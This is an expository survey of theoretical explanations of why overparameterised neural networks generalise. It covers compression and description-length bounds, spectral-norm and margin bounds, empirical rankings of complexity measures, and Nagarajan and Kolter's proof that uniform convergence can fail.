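The shortest general-purpose description of a function is the shortest program that computes it, and the length of that program is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. No algorithm can compute this length in general, but the length of any complete description is an upper limit, so the size of a compressed file is enough for a valid generalisation bound. The practical problem is making the file small enough for the bound to be useful.

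*Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces this approach to Arora and colleagues and to Zhou and colleagues. In 2018, Arora and colleagues related a network's description length to how well its layers withstand perturbations. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), Zhou and colleagues trained networks as usual, compressed them, and obtained the first non-vacuous bounds at a practical scale. For ImageNet, they compressed a network to 358 kilobytes and bounded its error at 96.5%. They called such bounds "far from tight" and estimated that about 30 kilobytes would be enough for a sharp one. By the square-root bound, a network of that size with 10% training error would have a true error of at most about 36%.

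Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, made the files much smaller by restricting training from the start. They wrote the weights as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Av,$$

where $\theta_0$ is a random starting point, $A$ is a fixed random matrix, and $v$ is a list of $d$ numbers, far fewer than the weights. A random seed reproduces $\theta_0$ and $A$, so only $v$ needs describing. Training adjusts $v$, then rounds its entries to a few levels that it learns at the same time. A variable-length code spends fewer bits on the common levels. The description also includes the levels themselves and the settings that the researchers chose by trial, such as $d$. For MNIST the result took 0.38 kilobytes.

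Lotfi and colleagues then put the description length into a PAC-Bayes bound, which extends the Occam bound to distributions over functions. The table gives their best upper limits on the true error, at 95% confidence. Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of small pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Error of random guessing | Bound, prior independent of the data | Bound, prior from part of the training data |
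|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

The bounds in the last column are much tighter, but they don't cover the whole of training. Lotfi and colleagues first trained a network on part of the data. They then described the final network by how it differs from that one, and computed the bound on the remaining examples. The difference took almost no bits to describe, so nearly all the learning had happened in the first stage, which the bound doesn't include. They conclude that such a bound is little more than a held-out test and doesn't explain generalisation. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* cites the 16.6% for CIFAR-10 as evidence that these bounds can be surprisingly tight, but the bound for the whole of training is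 58.2%.

That is still loose, but it moves in the right direction when the data change. After Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, the bound was 100% for every $d$ they tried. With small $d$ the networks couldn't fit the labels, and with large $d$ the description was longer than the training data. On real photographs, a convolutional network, which looks for the same local patterns everywhere in an image, had a better bound than a plain network with the same number of weights (500,000). When they shuffled the pixels instead, the convolutional network had the worse bound.

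These bounds cover only the compressed network. The 2018 work compressed a network trained in the ordinary way, while Lotfi and colleagues trained theirs in a small random subspace, which few people would do for any other purpose. To extend the guarantee to the original model, *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) adds the measured difference in loss between that model and a sparse substitute. But its allowance for error in that measurement is valid only for a function fixed in advance, so the guarantee relies partly on examples held out from the model's training.

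Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, object to the claim in the title of Lotfi and colleagues' paper. They argue that a tight bound need not identify the cause of generalisation, and that much of this bound's numerical value comes from the compressed network's large training error. They also find that the bound's description-length term barely changes as the training set grows. Lotfi and colleagues themselves report that their bounds favour networks with fewer weights, although larger networks tend to generalise better.

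### Shorter codes for language models

Language models have more training data per weight, so the code can be less extreme. The bound of Finzi and colleagues for the next token has the form

$$L \le \hat L + C\ln V + (\Sigma + \sqrt 2)\sqrt C,$$

where $\hat L$ is the training loss, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies between tokens, and $C$ is roughly the description length per training token. Lengths and losses are in nats, units of $1/\ln 2 \approx 1.44$ bits. They tested it at 99% confidence on Pythia, a public family of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, after rounding each weight to four bits. (The largest model didn't survive the rounding, so they left it out.) The guarantee covers the rounded model, with a small amount of random guessing mixed into its predictions to limit the worst possible loss. It doesn't cover the original.

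With 20 training tokens per weight, a code that uses four bits per weight gives $C = 4\ln 2/20 \approx 0.14$. Under this code, the description length doesn't depend on how much the model has learned, so it is the same after a few training steps as at the end of training.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by describing a training process instead of the weights. The method trains a "student" model on text that the student generates, selected using a "teacher" model trained on real text. At each step, the student generates many candidate batches using a random number generator with a public seed. A selection rule uses the teacher's probabilities to accept a batch that is a typical sample from the teacher. The student then trains on that batch.

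Only the index of the accepted batch goes into the description. Anyone with that index, the student's starting point and the seed can regenerate the batch and repeat the training step to get exactly the same student. The index takes about $\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|P_t)$ bits, where KL measures how far the teacher's distribution $Q_t$ is from the student's distribution $P_t$ at step $t$. If the two models agree, the step adds almost nothing to the description. The total length therefore doesn't depend directly on the number of weights, and unpredictable details of the real text don't add to it. Finding the right index could take about $2^{\mathrm{KL}}$ attempts, so Qiu and colleagues calculate the description's length without producing the description.

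The code uses about one bit per weight for models with 20 training tokens per weight. For a vocabulary of 50,000, and leaving out the small term with $\Sigma$, this reduces the penalty in the bound from about 2.0 nats at four bits per weight to 0.6. Qiu and colleagues report the best bounds so far for language models with billions of weights, better than four-bit rounding would give even if it did not harm the model. Their bounds also improve as the models grow. At a fixed loss, larger models have shorter descriptions, the opposite of the pattern in the 2022 image bounds. This may be partly because larger models use more computation in decoding.

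Under the new code, memorisation also lengthens the description. When Qiu and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass. After that, the training loss kept falling, but the description grew faster than the loss fell. As with the other compression bounds, the guarantee applies to a substitute, in this case the student trained on the teacher's samples, and does not directly cover the teacher.

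### Soft preferences for simple functions

Zhang and colleagues ended their 2016 paper by saying that nobody had yet found a formal measure by which such enormous networks are simple. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Andrew Gordon Wilson answers that description length is such a measure and that the theory is decades old. In his view, a learner can generalise by preferring some functions to others, which he calls a soft inductive bias, and it was a mistake to think that it must rule any out.

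His main example is a polynomial $\sum_j w_jx^j$ of very high degree, trained with the penalty

$$\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1.$$

The penalty is larger for high powers, so the polynomial fits a straight line to points that lie on one. But if the data are pure noise, it can still use high powers to fit every point. The same model generalises on structured data and memorises noise, like the image networks. In a comparison on three regression problems, a penalised polynomial of degree 15 did at least as well as both an unpenalised one and a quadratic at every sample size.

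Wilson's claim that Occam bounds also account for a mixture of signal and noise is harder to accept for functions that interpolate. Suppose each of 50,000 labels has a 10% chance of being replaced by a random class, so about 9% are wrong. Any function that fits them all must encode which labels are wrong and what those labels are, which takes about 36,000 bits. Its bound is then at least about 0.5 in either version, even if the rest of the function is very simple. A 5,000-bit rule that ignores the noise has a better bound, about 0.28, but training didn't return that rule.

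A more basic objection is that a short description shows that a function generalises, given that it fits the data, but not why training found that function. If training returned a function that fit the training images and failed on nearly all others, the Occam bound would still hold but be vacuous. We know why this doesn't happen for the polynomial, because its loss includes a preference for low powers, but an ordinary network's loss contains no term for description length.

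Wilson's suggested reason is that flat regions of weight space, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, take up a greater share of the volume in larger networks. Almost any search is therefore likely to end up in a flat region, where weights need less precision and so have shorter descriptions. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until some happened to fit the data, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. This is relevant because random guessing adds no bias of its own. But guessing is only practical for small tasks, since the chance of fitting a large training set by luck is tiny.

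The evidence from full-batch training is weaker. Lotfi and colleagues obtained a bound of 74.7% for a CIFAR-10 network trained with stochastic gradient descent and 75.3% for the same network trained with full-batch gradient descent. So the randomness of the batches matters little, but both methods follow the gradient and may share a bias towards simple functions. Wilson himself calls it an open question why larger models compress better. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not explain why the complexity of language models is low.

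### Training as a search for programs

Furman's essay *deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) goes further and proposes that training searches for short programs built from simple, reusable parts. The proposal is modelled on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of learning that considers every program and gives shorter ones more weight, but that no computer can carry out. On this hypothesis, training on true labels finds something close to the short program that produces them, while training on random labels, which have no such program, produces a lookup table.

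The clearest evidence comes from a small network that learned to add numbers modulo 113 from about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but did no better than chance on the others. Much later, its accuracy on the other pairs rose quickly to almost 100%. Researchers who examined the weights found that by then the network placed the numbers on circles and added them as angles.

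The Occam bound separates the two stages well. For a table of the roughly 3,800 training answers, the bound on the error rate is 470%, which guarantees nothing. For the rule `(a+b)%113`, which takes ten characters of program code including an end mark, or 80 bits, the bound is 1.6%. Both solutions fit the training pairs perfectly, and the same network represented first the table kind and then the rule kind.

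But the bound doesn't explain the change from one to the other. Furman attributes it in this experiment to weight decay, which favoured the more economical solution once the training error no longer influenced the weights, and says it is unclear how far that explanation extends. For larger networks, the evidence of program-like structure is less complete. Researchers have traced how an Inception network recognises a dog's head by combining detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. This makes the hypothesis plausible for parts of some networks, but doesn't show that training generally prefers short programs.

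It is also unclear what counts as a program in the hypothesis. A complete table of all 12,769 sums computes the same function as the method with angles. The Occam bound can use the shortest description of that function in either case, but Furman wants to count the table and the method as different programs. This requires a way to identify separate programs among continuously varying weights, which nobody has yet worked out.

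Furman acknowledges a remaining difficulty, which is that gradient descent uses only information about how the loss changes near the current weights, whereas known methods of searching through all programs take exponential time or worse. Furman suggests that the answer lies in the map from weights to functions, since the loss depends on the weights only through that map. Simple programs might be easy to reach, with more complex ones further along the same paths. Furman calls this speculative, and says that even if the argument for the map is right, it has "merely located the mystery, not resolved it".

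## Norms and margins of the trained network

Most description-length bounds apply to a compressed or specially trained substitute for the network people use. Norm-based bounds apply to the trained network itself, and computing them requires only the sizes of its weights and its scores on the training examples. The idea comes from linear classifiers. Suppose a flat boundary separates two classes with a wide empty gap around it, and training picks the boundary with the widest gap. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that a bound on the error can then depend on the width of the gap relative to the spread of the data, and not on the number of features $p$.

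### Margin, spectral norm and distance from initialisation

A network that classifies images gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. Its margin on a labelled example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. If a photograph of a cat scores 7 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and less for everything else, the margin is 3. A negative margin means a wrong prediction.

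Margins alone can't measure complexity, because doubling the weights of the last layer doubles every margin without changing any predictions. As Nagarajan explains, a bound that divided only by the margin would be invalid, since rescaling could make it as small as we like. Weight norms alone are also unreliable, because the usual training loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the scores grow, so training keeps enlarging the weights even after the network fits every example. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, warn that the norm then mostly reflects how long the network was trained.

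Comparing the margin with how strongly the network can amplify changes in its input corrects for the scale of the weights. The spectral norm $\|W\|$ of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Many networks apply the ReLU function between layers, which replaces negative numbers with zero and can't push two vectors further apart. In these networks, the distance the output moves is at most the distance the input moves multiplied by the product of the spectral norms. If the product is 100 and the margin on a photograph is 10, the photograph has to move a distance of at least 0.07 before the prediction can change. Doubling the weights in the last layer doubles both the product and the margin, so their ratio stays the same.

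Distance from initialisation, $\|W-Z\|_F$, measures how far training moved the weights from their random initial values $Z$ to their final values $W$. The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A wide network has so many weights that $\|Z\|_F$ is large before training. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, recall from their earlier work that $\|W\|_F$ grows with the square root of the width, but $\|W-Z\|_F$ doesn't grow with width. A bound can measure distance from $Z$ because $Z$ doesn't depend on the data.

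### Two spectral bounds

Take a ReLU network with $d$ weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_d$, at most $h$ units in each layer, and inputs of length at most $B$. Let $L_{S,\gamma}(f)$ be the fraction of training examples on which the margin is at most $\gamma$. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, prove that with high probability every such network and every $\gamma>0$ satisfy, up to constants and logarithms,

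$$L_D(f) \lesssim L_{S,\gamma}(f) + \frac{B}{\gamma\sqrt n}\left(\prod_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^d\left(\frac{\|W_i-M_i\|_{2,1}}{\|W_i\|}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

We can choose $\gamma$ freely. A larger $\gamma$ shrinks the second term but makes more training examples count as errors in the first. The product of spectral norms, multiplied by $B$ and divided by $\gamma$, measures amplification relative to the margin. The sum measures how far each layer is from a reference matrix $M_i$, relative to the layer's own spectral norm. The norm $\|\cdot\|_{2,1}$ adds up the lengths of the vectors of weights entering each unit. The reference matrices can be anything that doesn't depend on the data, such as zero or the initial weights. For a residual network, whose layers make small changes to their input, Bartlett and colleagues suggest the identity matrix.

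The proof replaces each weight matrix with a nearby one from a finite list. Each later layer can multiply the resulting error by at most its spectral norm, so the product of the spectral norms appears in the bound. The length of the list determines the other factor. As in structural risk minimisation, the proof gives each level of complexity its own share of the failure probability, so the bound can differ from network to network.

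Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, obtain a similar result by adding random noise to the weights:

$$L_D(f) \lesssim L_{S,\gamma}(f) + \frac{B\,d\sqrt h}{\gamma\sqrt n}\left(\prod_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|\right)\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|^2}}.$$

If the noise in layer $i$ is a matrix $U_i$ with a spectral norm of at most $\|W_i\|/d$, they show that the output moves by at most

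$$eB\left(\prod_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|\right)\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\|U_i\|}{\|W_i\|}.$$

They make the noise as large as possible while keeping this movement below $\gamma/4$, so that the predicted label stays the same for every example with a margin above $\gamma$. As in Wilson's flat regions, weights that tolerate more noise need less precision. The information needed to specify them is at most $\sum_i\|W_i\|_F^2/(2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and it takes the place of description length in the Occam bound. A large margin therefore has much the same effect on the bound as a short description. Nagarajan and Kolter restate this bound with $\|W_i-Z_i\|_F$ in place of $\|W_i\|_F$.

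The bound of Bartlett and colleagues is never worse than this one, up to logarithmic factors, and the two are about equal if all units in a layer have incoming weight vectors of the same length. Neither is certain to improve on the VC bound. In the most favourable case, where $B\prod_i\|W_i\|/\gamma$ is about 1, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro find that their bound beats the VC bound only if $\|W_i\|_F$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{h/d}\,\|W_i\|$. Unstructured random matrices don't satisfy this, so the weights need some structure, such as many similar units.

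The noise bound is also numerically large. If every matrix has rank one, the ratios $\|W_i\|_F/\|W_i\|$ are as small as possible. Even then, for five layers of width 1,024 and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the bound's second term is $\sqrt{d^3h/n}\approx1.5$ before constants and logarithms. Norm bounds for deep networks are therefore mainly interesting for whether they change in the right direction.

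### True labels, random labels and wider networks

A norm measure can pass the random-label test because the learned weights depend on the labels. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels, without regularisation. The raw margins were similar, but after division by the complexity terms of the bound, they were clearly smaller for random labels, which makes the bound larger. During training, the product of spectral norms kept growing after the generalisation gap had levelled off, but its ratio to the margin fell.

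The normalised margins also correctly made MNIST look much easier than CIFAR-10, but they made CIFAR-100 look as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues consider this consistent with the large test error on CIFAR-100. However, a network trained on CIFAR-100 can do better than guessing on test data, which is impossible when the labels are random, so the measure seems not to capture a real difference between the two tasks.

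*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur et al.) argues that a complexity measure should do more than take higher values for networks trained on random labels. A low value must be enough to guarantee a small generalisation gap, and networks trained in practice must have low values. The measure should also fall when a wider network generalises better, and when two networks fit the same training set by different training methods, it should be lower for the one that generalises better.

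"Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning" tested four measures, all relative to the margin: the product of Frobenius norms, the product of spectral norms and two path norms. A path norm multiplies the weights along each route from an input to an output, then adds up the absolute values or squares of these products. All four measures were higher for VGG networks trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 with random labels than for those trained with true labels. The difference grew with the number of examples, which makes sense because the network has to memorise every additional random label.

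A second experiment kept 10,000 correctly labelled images and added varying numbers of images with random labels. Every network fitted the 10,000 images perfectly, but the test error and the norms both rose with the number of random labels. The measures could therefore distinguish between networks with the same training error on the correctly labelled images.

The measures didn't explain why wider networks had lower test errors on MNIST, which a network with one hidden layer of 32 units could already fit. The measures fell as the width increased to 128 units, but beyond that the Frobenius measure and one of the path norms rose. The other path norm did better on its own, but the corresponding bound also includes the width, and the bound didn't explain the improvement either.

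### Bounds that grow with the training set

More training data should make a generalisation bound smaller. Nagarajan and Kolter tested this on fully connected networks with five layers of width 1,024. They trained on $n$ images from MNIST, updating the weights after each image, until the margin was at least 10 on 99% of the training images. Without this common stopping point, the norms would reflect the length of training. The test error fell in proportion to $n^{-0.43}$, but both spectral bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. With ten times as much data, the error is about 63% lower and the bounds are at least 4.8 times as large.

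The bound's growth comes from the weights. The distance from initialisation grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, and the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$. If the five layers contributed equally to the product, each spectral norm grew as $n^{0.2}$, so the ratio of distance to spectral norm also grew as about $n^{0.2}$. Multiplying this ratio by the product gives $n^{1.2}$, and dividing by the $\sqrt n$ in the bound leaves $n^{0.7}$, close to the measured rate. Simple bounds that count parameters are also vacuous, but they fall as $n^{-0.5}$.

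A different choice of $\gamma$ doesn't help much. Nagarajan and Kolter also tried the median margin, which grew as $n^{0.2}$, but the bounds still grew as $n^{0.48}$. This choice also counts half of the training examples as errors. The distance from initialisation still grew as $n^{0.35}$ with a squared-error loss, which has its minimum at a finite distance, so the cross-entropy loss isn't the only cause of the growth.

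Batch size made more difference. With 32 images per update instead of one, the bounds fell as $n^{-0.23}$, though the test error fell faster, as $n^{-0.44}$. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that small batches make the updates noisier and so carry the weights further from their starting point. At a fixed 16,384 training images, larger batches lowered the bounds by a factor of about 100, even though the test error rose slightly.

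Depth also affects how the bounds change with $n$. For a network with a single hidden layer of 50,000 units, the bounds were almost constant, falling at best as $n^{-0.066}$, while the error fell as $n^{-0.35}$.

To test whether a reference point closer to where training usually ends could replace the initial weights, Nagarajan and Kolter trained from the same initial weights on two separate samples. The distance between the two trained networks also grew with $n$, so no single reference point can stay close to both. All the networks on the straight line between them had about the same test error, which suggests that much of the distance has no effect on generalisation. These results led Nagarajan and Kolter to doubt uniform convergence itself, and they then proved that it can fail even when restricted to the functions that training selects.

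### Ranking thousands of networks

The experiments so far changed one or two things at a time. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, varied seven things: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and the training algorithm. Three settings for each gave $3^7=2{,}187$ convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. With repetitions and a second dataset, SVHN, which contains images of house numbers, they trained over 10,000 networks. They stopped training each one at about the same training loss, then compared more than 40 measures with the actual generalisation gaps.

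The basic score is Kendall's $\tau$, an average over all pairs of networks. A pair counts as $+1$ if the network with the higher value of the measure also has the larger generalisation gap, and $-1$ if it has the smaller gap. A perfect ranking therefore scores 1, a random one about 0 and a reversed one $-1$.

A high $\tau$ can be misleading because a single setting may influence both the measure and the gap. In these experiments, depth had a strong effect on the gap. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure that ranks networks correctly by depth, but ranks those of equal depth at random, would reach a $\tau$ of 0.362. They therefore computed a second score by comparing networks that differ in only one setting and averaging the results over the seven settings. The depth measure gets 0.11 on this score.

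| Measure | $\tau$ over all pairs | Average over single changes |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| VC dimension | −0.251 | −0.154 |
| Frobenius norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.484 | 0.516 |

The spectral bound ranked about 77% of the pairs in the wrong order. Its correlation was negative for all seven settings, and worst for depth. For example, more dropout usually reduced the gap but increased the norm. Path norm had a positive correlation for every setting. Sharpness did best. It measures how easily small changes to the weights raise the training error, and the version in the table scales each change to the size of the weight.

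These results are consistent with the experiments with random labels, which make the task much harder and so affect the norms. But Jiang and colleagues warn that mixing in random labels changes the dataset artificially, so a correlation found that way may not hold among networks trained normally on the same data. The spectral bound's correlation seems not to.

Dziugaite and colleagues object that averaging over single changes can still hide failures. A measure that is always wrong about one of ten kinds of change and right about the others has an average error of only 10%. They therefore looked at the worst case. Each test compared two settings that differ in one respect, such as depth 3 and depth 4, over many random seeds, and they discarded tests where the difference in the gap was too small to distinguish from noise. Networks of different widths and depths, trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN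 with different learning rates and training set sizes, gave 1.6 million comparisons for 24 measures.

Every measure predicted the wrong direction for all seeds in at least one test. Dziugaite and colleagues use this severe standard to find out where a measure works. Most measures handled changes in training set size well, although some based on Frobenius norms rose with more data, mainly in small, shallow networks. Norm measures did better than the others when the learning rate changed. Most measures failed in most tests that changed depth. Width was hard to judge because only 328 of 4,000 tests remained after Dziugaite and colleagues removed the noisy ones. As in the earlier study, path norms did well on average and spectral measures did badly.

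In a linear classifier, a norm can predict generalisation without causing it. The training rule fixes the scale of the weights, and at that scale a small norm means a wide margin between the classes. Multiplying the weights by ten after training changes the norm but not the predictions or the true error. We therefore can't expect a bound that uses the norm to keep predicting generalisation after every change we might make to a network.

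### Newer tests and bounds

Zhang and Louis suggest using such measures as diagnostics for comparing training runs, rather than as practically tight guarantees. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask whether sharpness and complexity together explain generalisation better than either does alone. They compare only pairs of networks in which one is both less sharp and less complex than the other, and count how often that network has the larger generalisation gap. This avoids combining the two measures in a formula.

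When Cheng and colleagues measured sharpness with tiny changes to the weights, the spectral norm gave the wrong answer for 81% of such pairs for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation (a standard rescaling of the signals inside a network). With larger changes, this fell to 4%, but sharpness accounts for much of that accuracy. In linear fits for several other settings, networks with larger spectral norms had smaller gaps at equal sharpness, the same reversal that Jiang and colleagues found. When Cheng and colleagues pooled networks with different architectures, the error rate was 28% with the spectral norm and 37% with the path norm, even with the better version of sharpness.

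Cheng and colleagues' "function norm", which is computed from the network's outputs, did much better, with an error rate of 2% in the same pooled test. It is the overall size of the scores on a fixed set of inputs, after subtracting the average score for each input, so it doesn't depend on how the weights represent the function. However, they define the gap by loss rather than by the number of mistakes. Larger scores increase the loss from confident mistakes, so this choice may favour the function norm. For a wide residual network without batch normalisation, every combination they tried was wrong for at least 27% of the pairs.

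There has also been progress on the bounds themselves. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, combine path norm with distance from initialisation. For a network with one hidden layer of $h$ units and $k$ classes, their measure is

$$\kappa = \sum_{j=1}^{h}\sum_{c=1}^{k}|v_{cj}|\,\|w_j-w_j^{(0)}\|_2,$$

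where $w_j$ contains the weights entering hidden unit $j$, $w_j^{(0)}$ contains their initial values, and $v_{cj}$ is the weight from that unit to the score of class $c$. A unit adds little if training hardly moved its incoming weights or if the scores hardly depend on it. Earlier bounds of this kind measured the distance for the whole layer at once and often contained the square root of the width. In the new bound, the width appears explicitly only in a logarithm. Lei and Xie also prove a lower limit on the Rademacher complexity of these networks that matches their upper limit up to a constant factor.

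In their experiments, the bound was below 1 for heavily overparameterised networks. They call this non-vacuous, though with ten equally common classes a bound must be below 0.9, the error rate of random guessing, to be informative. The result covers only networks with a single hidden layer, so it avoids the long product of spectral norms that grew quickly with training set size in the five-layer networks.

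## Uniform convergence over only the functions that training selects

A norm bound covers only the functions whose weights have a limited size, instead of the whole function class. That set still contains many functions that training would never return, and these may be why the bound is so large. We could therefore keep removing functions until only those that training selects are left. Nagarajan and Kolter proved their result for this extreme case.

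### The smallest set a bound can use

Fix the distribution $D$, the sample size $n$ and the training algorithm $A$, including its initial weights and the order in which it takes the examples. Each sample $S$ then leads to a single function $A(S)$. A bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$ may fail on a few samples, so we can choose a collection $\mathcal S$ of typical samples, with a total probability of at least $1-\delta$, and ignore the rest. On the typical samples, training returns the functions

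$$\mathcal H = \{A(S) : S \in \mathcal S\}.$$

Uniform convergence requires every function in $\mathcal H$ to have similar errors on the distribution and on every sample in $\mathcal S$. For a given choice of $\mathcal S$, the best possible guarantee is therefore

$$\sup_{T\in\mathcal S}\ \sup_{f\in\mathcal H}\ \big|L_D(f)-L_T(f)\big|.$$

Nagarajan and Kolter define the tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound, $\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$, as the smallest value that any choice of $\mathcal S$ can achieve. The choice may use complete knowledge of the distribution and the algorithm, which nobody has in practice. Removing more functions would exclude some that training returns, so the guarantee would no longer cover them. If $\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$ is large, every uniform convergence bound on the absolute difference between the two errors is at least as large.

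The formula evaluates each function on all typical samples, not only on the one that produced it. Nagarajan shows how this can go wrong, using an artificial learner. The inputs are Gaussian vectors, and the learned function is correct everywhere except at $-x$ for each training input $x$. Its true error is zero, since a new input has zero probability of equalling one of these $n$ points. But if we negate all the training inputs and label them correctly, we get a sample on which the learned function is always wrong. This sample is as likely as the original one, because the Gaussian distribution is symmetric. For any $\delta$ below 1/2, $\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$ is therefore 1, the largest possible value, even though the true error is zero.

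### A linear classifier with a million noise dimensions

Gradient descent can produce a similar defect without anyone building it in. In the main example of Nagarajan and Kolter, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each input has two parts. The signal part is $2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$, so it determines the label. The noise part $z$ is independent of the label. It has $N$ coordinates, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $32/N$, so its squared length is about 32.

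The classifier is linear and starts with all its weights at zero. Training takes one gradient step of size 1 for each example, to increase $y$ times the classifier's output. After $n$ examples, the weights are $2nu$ on the signal part and $\sum_j y_jz_j$ on the noise part. The signal weights point in the right direction, but the noise weights combine the noise from every training example.

Call $y$ times the output the signed output, which is positive when the classifier is right. The signal contributes $2nu\cdot 2u = 4$, so an input with noise $z$ has the signed output

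$$4 + y\,z\cdot\sum_{j=1}^n y_jz_j.$$

With $n=1{,}000$ examples and $N=1{,}000{,}000$ noise dimensions, one term in the sum for a training example is the squared length of the example's own noise, which is about 32. The other 999 terms come from unrelated noise vectors. Each term has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.032, so together they have a standard deviation of about 1. For a new example, all the terms come from unrelated noise vectors. If we reverse the noise of a training example but keep its signal and label, the 32 becomes $-32$.

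| Input | From the signal | From its own stored noise | Signed output, give or take about 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The classifier therefore fits all 1,000 training examples. It gets a new example wrong only if the unrelated terms fall about four standard deviations below their mean, which happens for about 4 examples in 100,000. But it gets all 1,000 noise-reversed examples wrong.

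The noise-reversed sample $S'$ is as likely as the training sample $S$, since Gaussian noise is symmetric around zero. The classifier can get all of $S'$ wrong and still be almost always right on fresh examples, because we built $S'$ from the classifier's own training data. If we instead fix the classifier and then draw 1,000 fresh examples, the chance that it gets them all wrong is about $10^{-4400}$.

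Unlike real networks, the classifier in this example gets worse with more data. With 10,000 training examples and the same million noise dimensions, the spread rises to 3.2 and the true error to about 11%. Nagarajan and Kolter regard this as a side effect of giving the classifier the exact signal direction. If it had to estimate that direction from the examples, part of its error would fall with more data, and with enough noise dimensions this part would dominate.

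### Why the bad samples cannot be excluded

The theorem of Nagarajan and Kolter covers any $\varepsilon>0$ and any $\delta$ below 1/4. If $N$ is large enough, at least of order $n\ln(n/\delta)$ and $n\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the generalisation gap of the linear classifier is at most $\varepsilon$, but

$$\varepsilon_{\text{alg}} \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

(The constants in their proof require more than a million noise dimensions for 1,000 examples, but the direct calculation above shows that a million is enough.)

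To prove the theorem, choose any collection $\mathcal S$ of typical samples with probability at least $1-\delta$. Draw a sample $S$ at random and reverse its noise to get $S'$. We want to avoid four events:

1. $S$ is not in $\mathcal S$. This has probability at most $\delta$.
2. $S'$ is not in $\mathcal S$. This also has probability at most $\delta$, because $S'$ has the same distribution as $S$.
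3. $A(S)$ has a true error above $\varepsilon$. For large $N$, this has probability at most $\delta$.
4. $A(S)$ gets at least one example in $S'$ right. For large $N$, this has probability at most $2\delta/3$.

The probabilities add up to less than $4\delta$, and so to less than 1. So there is at least one sample $S$ for which none of these events happens. For this sample, $A(S)$ belongs to $\mathcal H$ and $S'$ belongs to $\mathcal S$. The true error of $A(S)$ is at most $\varepsilon$ and its error on $S'$ is 1, so the two errors differ by at least $1-\varepsilon$. Since $\mathcal S$ was arbitrary, no choice of $\mathcal S$ can give a bound smaller than $1-\varepsilon$.

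Leaving the bad samples out of $\mathcal S$ is difficult because each function has its own bad samples, and $\mathcal S$ has to leave out the same ones for all functions. To separate every $S$ from its $S'$, we would have to drop at least one sample from each pair, which means dropping half of all samples by probability. In the worked example, the third and fourth events practically never happen, so we could discard 49% of all samples and the bound would still be above 0.999.

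This failure is consistent with the theorem that links learnability to finite VC dimension, because that theorem concerns success under every distribution, and here a single algorithm does well on a single distribution.

### Norms, margins and description lengths in the example

A standard norm bound for linear classifiers is proportional to the length of the weight vector times the length of the inputs, divided by the margin and by $\sqrt n$. Here the weight vector has length $6\sqrt n$, the inputs have length about 5.7, and the margin is about 36. The factors of $\sqrt n$ cancel, so the bound is about 0.94 before constants for every $n$. The theorem shows that a more detailed description of the weights would not help, because $\mathcal H$ already reflects everything about the weights that training produces.

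Counting small margins on training examples as errors, as the spectral bounds do, doesn't help either. Nagarajan and Kolter show that no choice of margin then guarantees an error rate below 1/2 at the required confidence, which is the error rate of random guessing between two equally common classes.

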